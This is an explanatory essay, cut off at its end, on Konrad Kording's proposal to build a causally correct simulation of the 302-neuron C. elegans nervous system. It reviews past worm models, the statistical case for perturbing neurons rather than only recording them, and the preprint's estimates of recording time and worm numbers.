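# Konrad Kording's case for simulating the entire nervous system of the worm C. elegans

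## What would count as a simulated worm, and why there is none yet

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that neuroscience should simulate a complete nervous system, starting with a worm's. In 2017, he and Eric Jonas published a controversial paper in which they studied a computer chip as if it were a laboratory animal and doubted that neuroscientists' methods could explain it. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* discusses the paper.

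The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*) has 302 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human, and biologists have had most of the map of how its neurons connect since 1986. Yet there is still no faithful computer model of this small nervous system. Kording says this is because biologists have mostly watched the worm's neurons, when they needed to switch them on and off and measure what followed.

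The fullest statement of this case is a preprint, *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023). Gal Haspel is the first author, Edward Boyden, a neuroengineer at MIT, is the second, and Kording is the last, the place biologists usually give a senior author. The author list grew from 26 names in the earliest text to 28 in the December 2023 version and 37 in the September 2024 revision, which also has a new title. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, names Boyden and Kording as the leaders of the proposal and reports its nickname, "The Worminator Project". Boyden and Kording (2025) restated the argument in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, which called for applying new tools to entire brains, starting with the worm. Kording makes the case alone only in a talk for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies.

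### The worm and its wiring

An adult *C. elegans* is about 1 mm long and 0.05 mm wide. Its body is transparent, so researchers can use a microscope to observe neurons in a living animal. Most adults are hermaphrodites, which have 302 neurons each. Every neuron has a name, and biologists can find the same one in each hermaphrodite. About two-thirds of the neurons are in the head. Most of the 302 change voltage gradually instead of firing all-or-nothing spikes as mammalian neurons do, which should let experimenters record and stimulate them at a slower pace.

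Neurons influence one another in several ways. At a synapse, one neuron releases a chemical that acts on its neighbour. A gap junction is a channel that lets current flow directly between two cells. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein fragments that can reach cells the neuron does not touch and have effects lasting from seconds to hours. The worm relies heavily on neuropeptides. In a survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count more than 300 of them in the worm's genome and 461 known peptide-receptor pairs.

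A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, without the strength or timing of the connections. John White and colleagues published the worm's in 1986 after about fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons with coloured pens through printed micrographs. They found roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions. Their map is a composite of five animals, among them a larva and a male. Combining animals matters more than it once seemed to, because later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. The preprint also calls for an annotated connectome, which would add which molecules sit where in the neurons and synapses.

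Researchers study the living nervous system mostly with light. Calcium imaging records neural activity through a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, which is a slow and indirect measure. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons respond to light, so that a flash can switch them on or off. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a neuron's activity, made to see what it causes elsewhere. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could determine it. Kording holds that the influence of one neuron on another is in general not identifiable from observation alone.

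### What the proposal asks for

Haspel and colleagues treat each neuron and each muscle cell as something that turns incoming activity into outgoing activity. The rule for doing so is the cell's input-output function, which gives its activity from its inputs, their recent history and the animal's internal state. In symbols, leaving the internal state aside,

y_j(t) = f_j(x_1, x_2, …, x_n),

where y_j(t) is the activity of cell j at time t and each x_i is the recent activity of a cell that influences it. Some of those cells act on j through neuropeptides, so the inputs are not simply the neurons that the connectome joins to j. The chemistry inside the cell can stay unknown as long as f_j comes out right.

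Once researchers have f_j for every cell, they link the functions so that each cell's output feeds into the cells it affects. Then they connect this simulated nervous system to a simulated body in a simulated world. The body and world are necessary because a worm that turns its head changes what it will smell next, and without that feedback the simulated nervous system would soon diverge from the real one.

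In the earliest version of the proposal, Kording and his co-authors defined a correct simulation as a causally correct "digital twin", a model that should react to any kind of stimulation as the real system does. The September 2024 revision replaces the single twin with a varied cohort of, say, 1,000 twins, which should react as a cohort of real worms does. This is an improvement because, if worms differ in their wiring, no individual can serve as the standard, and a model of the average worm might match no real worm. Under both versions, behaviour should also vary about as much among hundreds of simulations as it does among hundreds of animals. Neither definition puts a number on how close the match has to be, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the main problems of the whole field.

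A twin must crawl forward and backward, change speed, steer, turn and halt. It must pump food through its pharynx, the muscular throat, at the right times and rate. It must also defecate, lay eggs and, if male, carry out the fixed movements of mating. The authors want one model to do all of this, and they expect more complex behaviours, such as fleeing predators, finding mates and avoiding pathogens, to follow from these simpler ones.

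The list includes mating, but a model of the hermaphrodite's 302 neurons cannot reproduce the male's part in it. The male has about 80 neurons that the hermaphrodite lacks, most of them for mating. Meeting the list strictly would therefore require simulating the nervous systems of both sexes.

Kording and his colleagues deliberately leave out learning because they judge that it takes too long, and they cover only behaviour that a recording of some minutes can capture. They have postponed learning, since their ultimate aim in the 2023 text is still a model that captures plasticity. Worms learn to prefer odours they have met together with food and to avoid chemicals they have met together with harm. In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025), a former worm researcher regards the lack of learning in a recent model as a glaring omission, given that even genetically identical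 worms differ from one another. The restriction seems reasonable for a first target, but a simulated worm could pass every test on the list without being able to learn from experience.

In his Foresight talk, *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, Kording gives a shorter definition, asking for a simulation that describes all activities, all behaviours and the effect of any stimulation. Taken literally, "all behaviours" includes learning, so the talk sets a higher bar than the preprint does. The demand about stimulation is the hardest to fake. Playing back a recording would reproduce one worm's activity on one afternoon, and a well-made puppet could reproduce the behaviour. But a model can reliably predict what happens when someone silences two neurons that have never been silenced together only if the causes inside it are right.

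A connectome alone meets none of Kording's demands. Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, whom Haspel and colleagues quote, wrote in 2013 that one could not work out the dynamics of even two neurons from the wiring diagram without also knowing the strengths and time courses of the connections.

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe and Lawrence Hu joined the connectome of *C. elegans* to a simulated fruit fly. The fly's body sent sensory signals into the worm's network, and the group trained an artificial neural network by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. The group presents the exercise as a warning that a model can match behaviour without matching biology. That is also a good reason for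 Kording's third demand.

In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Kording usually says "simulate", but the proposal is for something closer to emulation, at the level of single cells.

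### The attempts so far

The first efforts date from the 1990s. A physical model of the worm's crawling appeared in 1991, and teams in Oregon and Japan announced larger projects late in the decade that never got going, according to a history in the magazine Asterisk. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The group did not know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that made the model respond as a real worm would. Much of the later work has had to fill in unknown values in a similar way.

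OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter a New Year's resolution to simulate all 302 neurons. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in San Diego, saw the message, and by early 2011 the two had a team. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe an open, modular engine that lets anyone add new data or swap in a better component. By 2018, when the project published a second overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, it had connected a set of neuron models to a detailed soft body that moves in fluid or gel.

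Electrical recordings existed for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, so the team had to infer other values for its neuron models from related channels in other species. Signals also ran only from the neurons to the body. The virtual worm could crawl, but it could not learn or seek out food by smell.

David Dalrymple's Nemaload, a parallel project at MIT, started from the idea that Kording now defends. Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. Nemaload was meant to supply the missing symbols by using optogenetics to perturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times. In 2011 Dalrymple put the probability of a complete functional simulation by the start of 2020 at 99.8%. Asterisk reports that Dalrymple left the project in 2012, while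 Nemaload's own page dates the project to "circa 2011–2013". The planned final test was stricter than the preprint's in one respect, because Dalrymple wanted to copy worms that had learned different things and show that each copy behaved according to what its original had learned.

The most detailed recent model is BAAIWorm, from Beijing. Lei Ma's team published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. In the model, the brain moves the body, and the body's new position changes what the brain senses, which completes a feedback loop that OpenWorm had left open. According to a passage of the paper that the Lifeboat Foundation reprinted, the network has 136 neurons, which earlier studies had tied to sensing and locomotion. These are 45 percent of the worm's neurons. The simulated worm's only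 behavior is zigzagging towards an attractive chemical.

Zanichelli and colleagues checked the model's individual neurons against electrical recordings from five representative cells and grouped the remaining neurons with these by function. They then adjusted the connections by computer until the correlations among the simulated neurons resembled those observed in calcium recordings of worms. When they removed connections from the finished model, its forward movement got worse, but one would have to make the same cuts in living worms to find out whether they have the same effect.

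Other groups have included more neurons. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) coupled 279 neurons, 92 percent of the total, to muscles and a body. That would pass the 90 percent threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for calling a model "whole-brain". *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes a later system, modWorm, which includes the complete connectome and simulates crawling forward and backward in response to stimuli. The number of neurons is therefore no longer the obstacle, but neither model is based on a measured input-output function for each cell.

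The newest work is narrower. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons that switch the worm between forward movement and reversal. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes running a small worm model on a brain-inspired chip, and lists the lack of complete biological ground truth among the remaining barriers to neural simulation. As of December 2026, no published model comes close to meeting the preprint's definition.

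Haspel and colleagues credit OpenWorm with a massive step in the right direction but say it stalled because "data was the limiting factor all along." The record mostly supports this. Modellers from Hiroshima to Beijing had to borrow or tune numbers that nobody had measured. An ordinary computer can run a worm-sized model, so computing power was not the obstacle. By the count of Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings in late 2025 still covered only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and no simulation included neuropeptides.

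This shows that modellers lacked the data they needed, but not that the data would have been enough, because nobody has yet had it and tried. The data was still missing a decade after Nemaload. Looking back, Dalrymple admitted to having been overconfident about the microscopes and machine learning of 2012, and even more overconfident that others would continue the work. By Dalrymple's estimate, almost nobody worked towards the goal between 2014 and 2017. The project needed advances in half a dozen specialities at once, a partial result was of little use to anyone, and a young scientist who took it on would have published few papers.

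## Why Kording says neurons must be stimulated, not only watched

On Kording's view, more recordings of the usual kind would not have rescued the earlier models. In the abstract of his Foresight talk, Kording describes how researchers usually proceed: they observe the activity of neurons and estimate from it how the neurons influence one another. He calls this problem "generally ill-posed", meaning that the data do not single out one answer. The 2024 revision of the preprint, *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, gives the reasoning more fully. It comes down to four claims:

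1. A simulation that predicts the effect of any stimulation needs each neuron's causal response to its inputs.
2. Wiring, behaviour and passive recording do not determine that response.
3. Stimulating neurons while recording all of them does determine it.
4. In *C. elegans*, experimenters can do both.

The first claim nearly follows from the definition of success. The only difficulty is how finely activity must be measured. Haspel and colleagues acknowledge that a single worm neuron can keep signals in different parts of the cell separate and so perform several computations at once. One activity value is not enough for such a neuron, so experimenters would have to measure each compartment.

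### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Bargmann and Marder objected in 2013 that wiring diagrams omit the strengths and time courses of connections. Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton measured how much this matters in the worm in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons all carried a light-sensitive protein and a calcium indicator. They held each worm still, aimed a 0.3- or 0.5-second pulse of light at one neuron, watched how the other neurons responded, and moved on to another neuron 30 seconds later. They did this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, or at most about 9,000 stimulations.

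The resulting atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, about 6 percent, stimulating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The group considers this a lower bound because many pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence.

To compare the atlas with the wiring, the group built a model from the connectome, using synapse counts as connection strengths, gene expression to decide which connections excite and which inhibit, and common assumptions about timing. The group then stimulated each neuron in the model. Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the overall match was poor. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses the average response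 for every pair, and this model's R² was below 0. When the group let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every existing connection, the match improved but stayed poor.

Neuropeptides explain part of the gap. The neuron RID has few outgoing wired connections, all weak, and the model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In real worms they responded strongly, but the responses shrank or vanished in mutants that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Biologists can now map some of this signalling without stimulating neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) combines anatomy, gene expression and tests of which peptides bind which receptors into a draft map of the worm's "wireless" connections. Like the wiring diagram, this map shows which neurons could signal to which others, but not how strongly they do.

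Later work from the same laboratory has complicated Randi's result, which seems to strongly support Kording's case. An August 2025 news report in The Transmitter, *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, describes two follow-up studies that seem to conflict. One of them, *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), found that the best-connected neurons in the wiring were almost entirely different cells from the best-connected neurons in the atlas. The only overlap was AVEL and AVER, a pair involved in backward movement.

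In the other study, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues fitted a linear model to the stimulation data, allowing connections only where the connectome has synapses. They tested it on worms left out of the fitting. The model's predictions matched the measured responses 92 percent as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Performance fell sharply when the group shuffled the connectome, and adding connections that the real connectome lacks did not improve it. The model could explain responses between neurons with no direct connection by passing signals through several others.

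The 92 percent is relative to a ceiling, which is how well one group of worms predicts another's responses. If that correlation were 0.5, for example, 92 percent of it would be 0.46. Creamer also told The Transmitter that variability between animals could hide some of the signalling that happens outside synapses. Even so, the result is good evidence that the connectome rules out many candidate models. It does not show that the connectome can replace stimulation, since Creamer's group got the strengths of the connections from stimulation data. Kording could readily accept using the connectome to narrow down the models and stimulation to estimate the connection strengths.

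A fly study challenges Kording's argument further. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues predicted neurons' activity without having recorded it, using the measured connectivity of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways and a specification of the computation that the circuit performs. So wiring can be enough when researchers already know what a circuit is for. This is a real but narrow exception to the claim that wiring does not determine a neuron's response. Nobody can specify a single task for the worm's whole nervous system, which controls crawling, feeding and egg-laying with overlapping sets of cells.

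### What behaviour leaves open

Behaviour constrains a model even less than wiring does. Haspel and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Prinz, Bucher and Marder as evidence that many different neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a motor neuron receives 3 units of excitation and 1 of inhibition in one worm, and 5 and 3 in another. The net input is 2 in both, so the worms bend by the same amount and their crawling looks the same on film. If an experimenter silences the inhibitory neuron, the net input rises to 3 in the first worm and 5 in the second.

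The digital sphinx, the fly body that walked with a worm's connectome, is an extreme case of the same problem. Tuthill, Brunton and their colleagues connected the fly's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random and never adjusted the worm's own connections, so all the learning happened in the artificial network that drove the legs. They released the work two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

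The journal eLife published the paper by Tuthill and colleagues, with its reviews, on 17 August 2026. Its editors rated the finding "valuable" and the evidence for the basic claim "solid". One of the three reviewers complained that the group had asserted, but not tested, that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, and asked for runs with random and shuffled wiring. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network might have used real rhythm-making circuits in the connectome. For a similar reason, the third doubted that the model was "scientifically meaningless", and suspected that a worm's connectome would be harder to train for visual navigation than for walking.

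The missing controls matter for explaining why the sphinx walks, but they matter much less for Kording's purpose, because the model walked like a fly even though a fly does not have a worm's nervous system. Tuthill and colleagues attribute the cyclic activity in the worm's neurons to sensory signals from the stepping legs, which would make the body the source of the rhythm. The third reviewer's best question was how the group could have found out that its model was wrong if it had not known from the start. Kording's answer is to silence the same neuron in the model and in the animal and compare the effects.

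### Two inputs that fire together

It is harder to argue that passive recording is insufficient than that observing behaviour is, since recording shows the neurons themselves. The argument is statistical, and Haspel and colleagues illustrate it with two correlated neurons that feed the same target.

Let the target's activity be

y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + noise,

where x_1 and x_2 are the two inputs and w_1 and w_2 are the strengths that the experimenter wants to know. Say the true strengths are 0.8 and 0.2. Each input has a variance of 1, so does the noise, and the inputs have a correlation of 0.98. Their covariance matrix, which lists how much each input varies and how much they vary together, is

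C = [1, 0.98; 0.98, 1].

The sum x_1 + x_2 then has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2(0.98) = 3.96, and the difference x_1 − x_2 has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2(0.98) = 0.04. The sum varies enough for the experimenter to see how the target responds to it, but the difference barely varies. After 100 independent observations, the standard error is about 0.1 for w_1 + w_2 but 1 for w_1 − w_2. The true value of w_1 − w_2 is 0.6, so a standard error of 1 is too large to show which neuron matters more.

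Now let the experimenter add a random kick to each input, independent of the other kick and of everything else in the worm, also with a variance of 1. Each input's own variance rises by 1. The covariance between them does not change, because the kicks have nothing to do with each other. The new matrix is

C + I = [2, 0.98; 0.98, 2],

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The variance of the difference jumps from 0.04 to 2.04, and the error in w_1 − w_2 falls to 0.14. To get that error down to 0.1, the experimenter would need about 200 observations with kicks and 10,000 without.

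The size of this benefit depends on how often each neuron is stimulated. Haspel and colleagues suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive protein, so that most worms carry it in one, two or three neurons. The stimulation is easy, because one flash can illuminate the whole animal. But averaged over all the worms, the added term is I/150 instead of I.

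| Experiment, 100 observations | Error in w_1 + w_2 | Error in w_1 − w_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Kicks to both neurons in every worm | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Kicks to each neuron in 1 worm in 150 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

With stimulation this weak, the less demanding design hardly improves on watching. Stronger flashes would help, but Haspel and colleagues want the light as weak and brief as possible so that its effects do not spread. They also suggest damping the activity of all neurons during the experiment, which would shrink the natural correlations and make the effects of stimulation easier to detect. That could work, but it would mean measuring the neurons in a worm whose neural activity is unusually low.

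### Causes nobody recorded

Passive recording needs more observations when inputs are correlated, but it can still work. The watcher in the example catches up with 10,000 observations. "Ill-posed" accurately describes a different problem, but it is too strong a word for this one unless the two inputs are perfectly correlated.

Suppose neurons X and Y have no connection, but a third cell that nobody recorded drives both. Let X and Y each equal the hidden cell's activity plus independent noise, where the hidden activity and each noise term have a variance of 1. A regression of Y on X gives a slope of 1/2, although X's true influence on Y is 0. More data makes the experimenter more confident in the wrong answer. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, ran a simulation of this kind and found a large bias regardless of sample size.

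Even when X is stimulated at random, with variance 1, the same regression gives 1/3, which is still wrong. To correct the error, Pospisil and colleagues use the record of the stimulation in a method called instrumental variables, which divides how much Y changes with the laser by how much X changes with it. The experimenter sets the laser at random, so the hidden cell cannot be correlated with it. If Y does not change with the laser, the estimate goes to zero, as it should. Using the connectome as a starting assumption that later data could overrule improved the group's estimates in a simulated fly brain at least tenfold.

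Recording every neuron would remove many of the hidden causes, which is why Haspel and colleagues want complete recording along with stimulation. Some would remain, because calcium imaging does not show neuropeptides, and movement of the brain under the microscope can make the activity of unrelated neurons appear correlated. Worm recordings also still miss about half of the neurons, so many hidden causes remain in current data. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that passive recordings are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters, though they thank Kording and Boyden among the many experts they consulted.

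A model fitted to passive recordings can match them and still mispredict what happens when neurons are stimulated. In the recent paper *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Megan Morrison and Lai-Sang Young fitted a model of 15 neurons to 22 passive recordings, using the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input. The model switched between forward and backward states much as real worms do, and it matched the correlations between neurons. They then stimulated the model's neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi's atlas. The forward neurons consistently inhibited the backward ones in the model, but in the worms they inhibited some and excited others.

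This is the failure Kording warns of, in which a model gets the correlations right but the causes wrong. However, the passive data may not be the reason for it. Morrison and Young suspect the mismatch comes from pathways through neurons they left out, and a model with the same gaps might also have failed if fitted to stimulation data. A fairer test would fit one model twice, once to passive and once to stimulated recordings of the same neurons, and compare how well each version predicts responses to new stimulations.

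### What stimulation has shown so far

Haspel and colleagues tested their idea in a simulation. They generated about 1,000 random connectomes. At every step, each neuron added up its weighted inputs and some noise, subtracted a threshold of 0.5, and passed the result through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They varied the noise a thousandfold and the share of possible connections that existed from 1 to 50 percent (it is about 6 percent in the worm). Each perturbation reached between 1 and 50 percent of the neurons. In the results they show, which are for networks of 100 neurons, longer recording reduced the prediction error somewhat, perturbation reduced it much more, and combining the two worked best.

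So stimulation helps a great deal in a simple system, as the two-neuron example suggests. How much it would help in a worm is less clear, because the simulated neurons all obeyed the same rule, responded only to the latest state of the network, and had no neuropeptides or changing internal states. The breeding scheme would also stimulate a smaller share of neurons than any the group simulated, about two of a worm's 302 on average, or 0.7 percent.

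The best evidence that experimenters can stimulate and record neurons in living worms on the scale required is Randi's atlas. The group observed 186 of the 188 neurons in the head at least once and stimulated most of them individually. The atlas still falls short of what the argument needs. It leaves out the nerve cord and the tail. The genetic additions also impaired the worms, which crawled at 0.02 mm per second after receiving the drug that switches on the light-sensitive protein, compared with 0.15 mm per second for ordinary worms. Randi and colleagues accept that signals may travel differently in such worms. They also held the worms still, as the preprint's concrete plan would, so neither experiment can capture how the bending of the body feeds back on the neurons. Haspel and colleagues list body shape among the influences that a model must include.

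### Detours, combinations and moods

Stimulation can also mislead experimenters, because its effects spread through intermediate neurons. Suppose neuron A excites B with a strength of 0.5, and B excites C with a strength of 0.5. Stimulating A by 1 changes C's activity by 0.25, even though A has no direct connection to C. An experimenter who recorded only A and C might add a direct connection of 0.25 to the model. If the model also included the path through B, it would count the effect twice and predict a change of 0.5.

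The atlas by Randi and colleagues measures "effective" connections, which include every route between two neurons. The shortest wired route between neurons that responded to each other averaged 2.1 steps. A simulation built from input-output functions needs the direct effects. In principle, these can be worked out if the neurons in between are also recorded, as Creamer's model tries to do. But calcium signals are slow, and the atlas averages each response over 30 seconds, long enough for a signal to pass through several cells. Randi and colleagues warn that recovering direct connections might take cleaner measurements than theirs.

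Stimulating neurons one at a time can also miss the effects of combined inputs. If a neuron fires only when two others are active together, stimulating either one alone does nothing, so a map of single stimulations shows no influence. Haspel and colleagues criticize the existing maps for this reason, since they give average linear effects, and Randi and colleagues likewise call for experiments that stimulate several neurons at once. Creamer's linear model successfully predicted responses to stimulating neurons one at a time, so its success does not show that combinations are unimportant.

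Averaging responses raises another difficulty. In Randi's worms, the response of one neuron to another varied between trials and between worms in size, shape and sometimes even sign. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* raises the related objection that worms can learn within a minute-long trial, so a map averaged over trials cannot explain how behaviour changes over seconds to minutes. Kording's input-output functions allow for internal state, but a state such as hunger or arousal is then another input to measure or control. If one neuron excites another in a hungry worm and inhibits it in a fed one, mixing the two conditions in an experiment could make the first neuron appear to have no effect on the second.

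## How much data, how many worms and how much money

Haspel and colleagues argue that the stimulation experiments are feasible even on conservative assumptions, and they support this with an experimental design and an estimate of the recording time. An error in the estimate overstates the recording time by a factor of 24. But the design needs far more worms than one would expect from the recording time, and it may stimulate them too sparsely.

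### The proposed experiment

The laboratory would keep a reservoir of worms of the same age and paralyse them with a drug. A microfluidic device, which moves small animals through narrow liquid-filled channels, would then lay ten adult hermaphrodites side by side under a microscope. Past experiments needed a lot of manual handling, which would be impractical with many thousands of worms.

The suggested microscope, SCAPE 2.0, sweeps a sheet of light through the tissue to build three-dimensional images. About ten times a second, it can scan a volume of 1 by 1 by 0.05 mm, which is enough for all ten worms. Haspel and colleagues want at least ten scans a second and preferably 100, so the microscope only just meets their minimum.

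They would tell the neurons apart using NeuroPAL, a strain of worm whose neurons glow in the same pattern of colours in every animal. Software needs more work before it can match neurons automatically across thousands of worms, but the plan would still work if matching failed in some of them.

To stimulate neurons, the laboratory would use the breeding scheme that puts the light-sensitive protein in a few random neurons, which is much cheaper than aiming a laser at chosen cells. Worms that end up with the protein in no neurons would serve as controls. A calcium indicator would show the responses in a colour distinct from the NeuroPAL colours and the stimulating light.

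After recording the worms' activity, the laboratory would image some of them with expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue until the synapses are visible under a light microscope. This would give an annotated connectome for the same animals, although tracing the connectome would require better computer vision than exists now.

The last step is to fit the model, and Haspel and colleagues suggest using transformers, the kind of artificial neural network behind large language models. In the 2023 text, they propose a separate transformer for each neuron, which would learn to predict that neuron's output from its inputs. In the 2024 revision, the system first learns to predict neural activity and movement from what the worm senses. The 2023 version is closer to the original idea of measuring one input-output function per cell.

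### The recording time

In an appendix, Haspel and colleagues estimate how long they would have to record. Their formula is

T = c² × K × Δt₀.

Here Δt₀ is the time needed to work out the response of a neuron with a single input. They put it at 10 seconds, enough for about 100 observations.

K is the number of terms in a neuron's input-output function. They write the function as a weighted sum,

f(x) = W_1 g_1(x) + W_2 g_2(x) + … + W_K g_K(x),

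where each g_k is a simple function of the inputs, such as the activity at one synapse or the product of the activity at two. The experiment has to estimate the K weights.

The factor c is a penalty for correlated inputs. The standard error of a weight is roughly σ/(s√L), where σ is the noise, L is the number of observations and s is the standard deviation of the matching pattern of input. If one pattern varies a third as much as another, the experimenter needs nine times as many observations to estimate its weight equally well, which is why c is squared. Haspel and colleagues expect stimulation to bring c down to about 1, and they take 3 as the worst case. With K = 10,000, this gives

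T = 3² × 10,000 × 10 s = 900,000 s.

They correctly convert this to 15,000 minutes, but then to 250 days. The correct figure is 250 hours, or about 10.4 days. Their own example in the 2024 revision, 900 worms recorded for 1,000 seconds each, also adds up to 250 hours. Correcting this slip of units helps their case. With ten worms under the microscope at once, the imaging would take only 25 hours, plus loading time.

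The formula's result also depends heavily on c. Haspel and colleagues report that in passive recordings of a few hundred neurons, the least variable patterns are typically thousands of times smaller than the most variable. If c were 1,000, the same calculation would give more than 3,000 years.

Haspel and colleagues write in the appendix that "no one knows" K, the number of terms a neuron needs. They think it is between 1,000 and 100,000, and the recording time varies a hundredfold across that range.

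| Terms per neuron (K) | What the terms would cover | Recording time with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Each synapse acting alone | 45 minutes |
| 1,000 | Interactions between any two synapses | 25 hours |
| 10,000 | The preprint's working estimate | 250 hours |
| 100,000 | Many three-way interactions | 2,500 hours, or 104 days |

The number is so uncertain because it depends heavily on how many inputs a neuron has. A neuron with 30 synapses has 435 possible pairs of inputs and 4,060 possible triples, so 10,000 terms would be more than enough for all of them. But if neuropeptides from other cells bring the number of inputs to 100, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The neuron's response may also depend on what each input was doing a moment ago, and every extra moment adds more terms. Haspel and colleagues expect most combinations not to matter, partly because many synapses are far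 apart on the cell. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it for the whole nervous system.

Even at the pessimistic end of their range, 2,500 hours of worm time, imaging ten worms at a time would take about ten days. Recording time is not an obstacle if the rest of the formula is right.

### How often two neurons light up together

The formula gives the total seconds of recording but not the number of worms they must come from. That number matters a lot in this design because each worm can only show the effects of stimulating the few neurons that carry the protein.

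If each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of carrying the protein, Haspel and colleagues expect about 80 percent of worms to carry it in one, two or three neurons. The binomial distribution gives 72 percent, with 13 percent of worms carrying it in none and 14 percent in more than three, but this discrepancy is harmless.

Their claim about combinations is a bigger problem. They expect one set-up to process 50,000 worms a year and say this would sample all combinations of inputs. The preprint does not show the arithmetic. A given pair of neurons would both carry the protein in 1 in 22,500 worms (150²), and a given triple in 1 in about 3.4 million (150³).

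| Number of worms | Worms with a given neuron stimulated | With a given pair | With a given triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |
| 50,000 | 333 | 2.2 | 0.015 |
| 200,000 | 1,333 | 8.9 | 0.06 |

So a year's work would cover single neurons very well and pairs thinly. About 11 percent of the 45,451 possible pairs and more than 98 percent of the 4.5 million possible triples would never occur. The claim to sample all combinations is therefore false for triples and only roughly true for pairs. With the 900 worms in the preprint's example, 96 percent of pairs would never occur, so the claim would be false for pairs too.

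The experimenters would not need to test every triple. Most neurons in the worm do not share a target, and a good model should predict untested combinations. An interaction between two inputs can also show up when a flash stimulates only one of them, because the other keeps fluctuating by itself. But the second input then comes from the worm's natural activity, whose correlations are a problem. This approach also conflicts with the suggestion that experimenters damp the activity of all neurons, because damping would remove the fluctuations along with the correlations.

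The same sparseness casts doubt on the assumption that c is at most 3. In the appendix, stimulation lowers c because it acts at random on all the terms g_k, including the products of two or three inputs. With 30 synapses and 10,000 terms, nearly all the terms are such products, but the proposed worms would rarely receive a flash to both inputs in a pair, let alone all three in a triple.

Even for single inputs, c is likely to be too high. The two neurons in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.98 and receive random kicks as large as their natural activity. If the kicks reach both neurons in every worm, c is 1.7, well within the assumed range. If each neuron can respond in only 1 worm in 150, c is about 8.6. With K still at 10,000, the recording time rises from 250 hours to roughly 2,100. Experimenters could manage that, but the example has only two inputs, and the correlations in a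 whole nervous system are worse.

The obvious remedy is to put the protein in more neurons. If each neuron had a 1-in-15 chance of carrying it, each worm would have about 20 responsive neurons. A given pair would then occur in 222 of 50,000 worms and a given triple in about 15, and c in the two-neuron example would fall to 5. But a single flash would set off all 20 neurons at once, and their effects would spread and overlap. Haspel and colleagues want to limit such spreading. Yet stimulation worked well in their own simulation, where perturbations reached up to half of the network, so the less sparse design seems worth trying.

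### Paralysed worms, slow signals and individual differences

The design has three further weaknesses, and Haspel and colleagues are aware of all of them.

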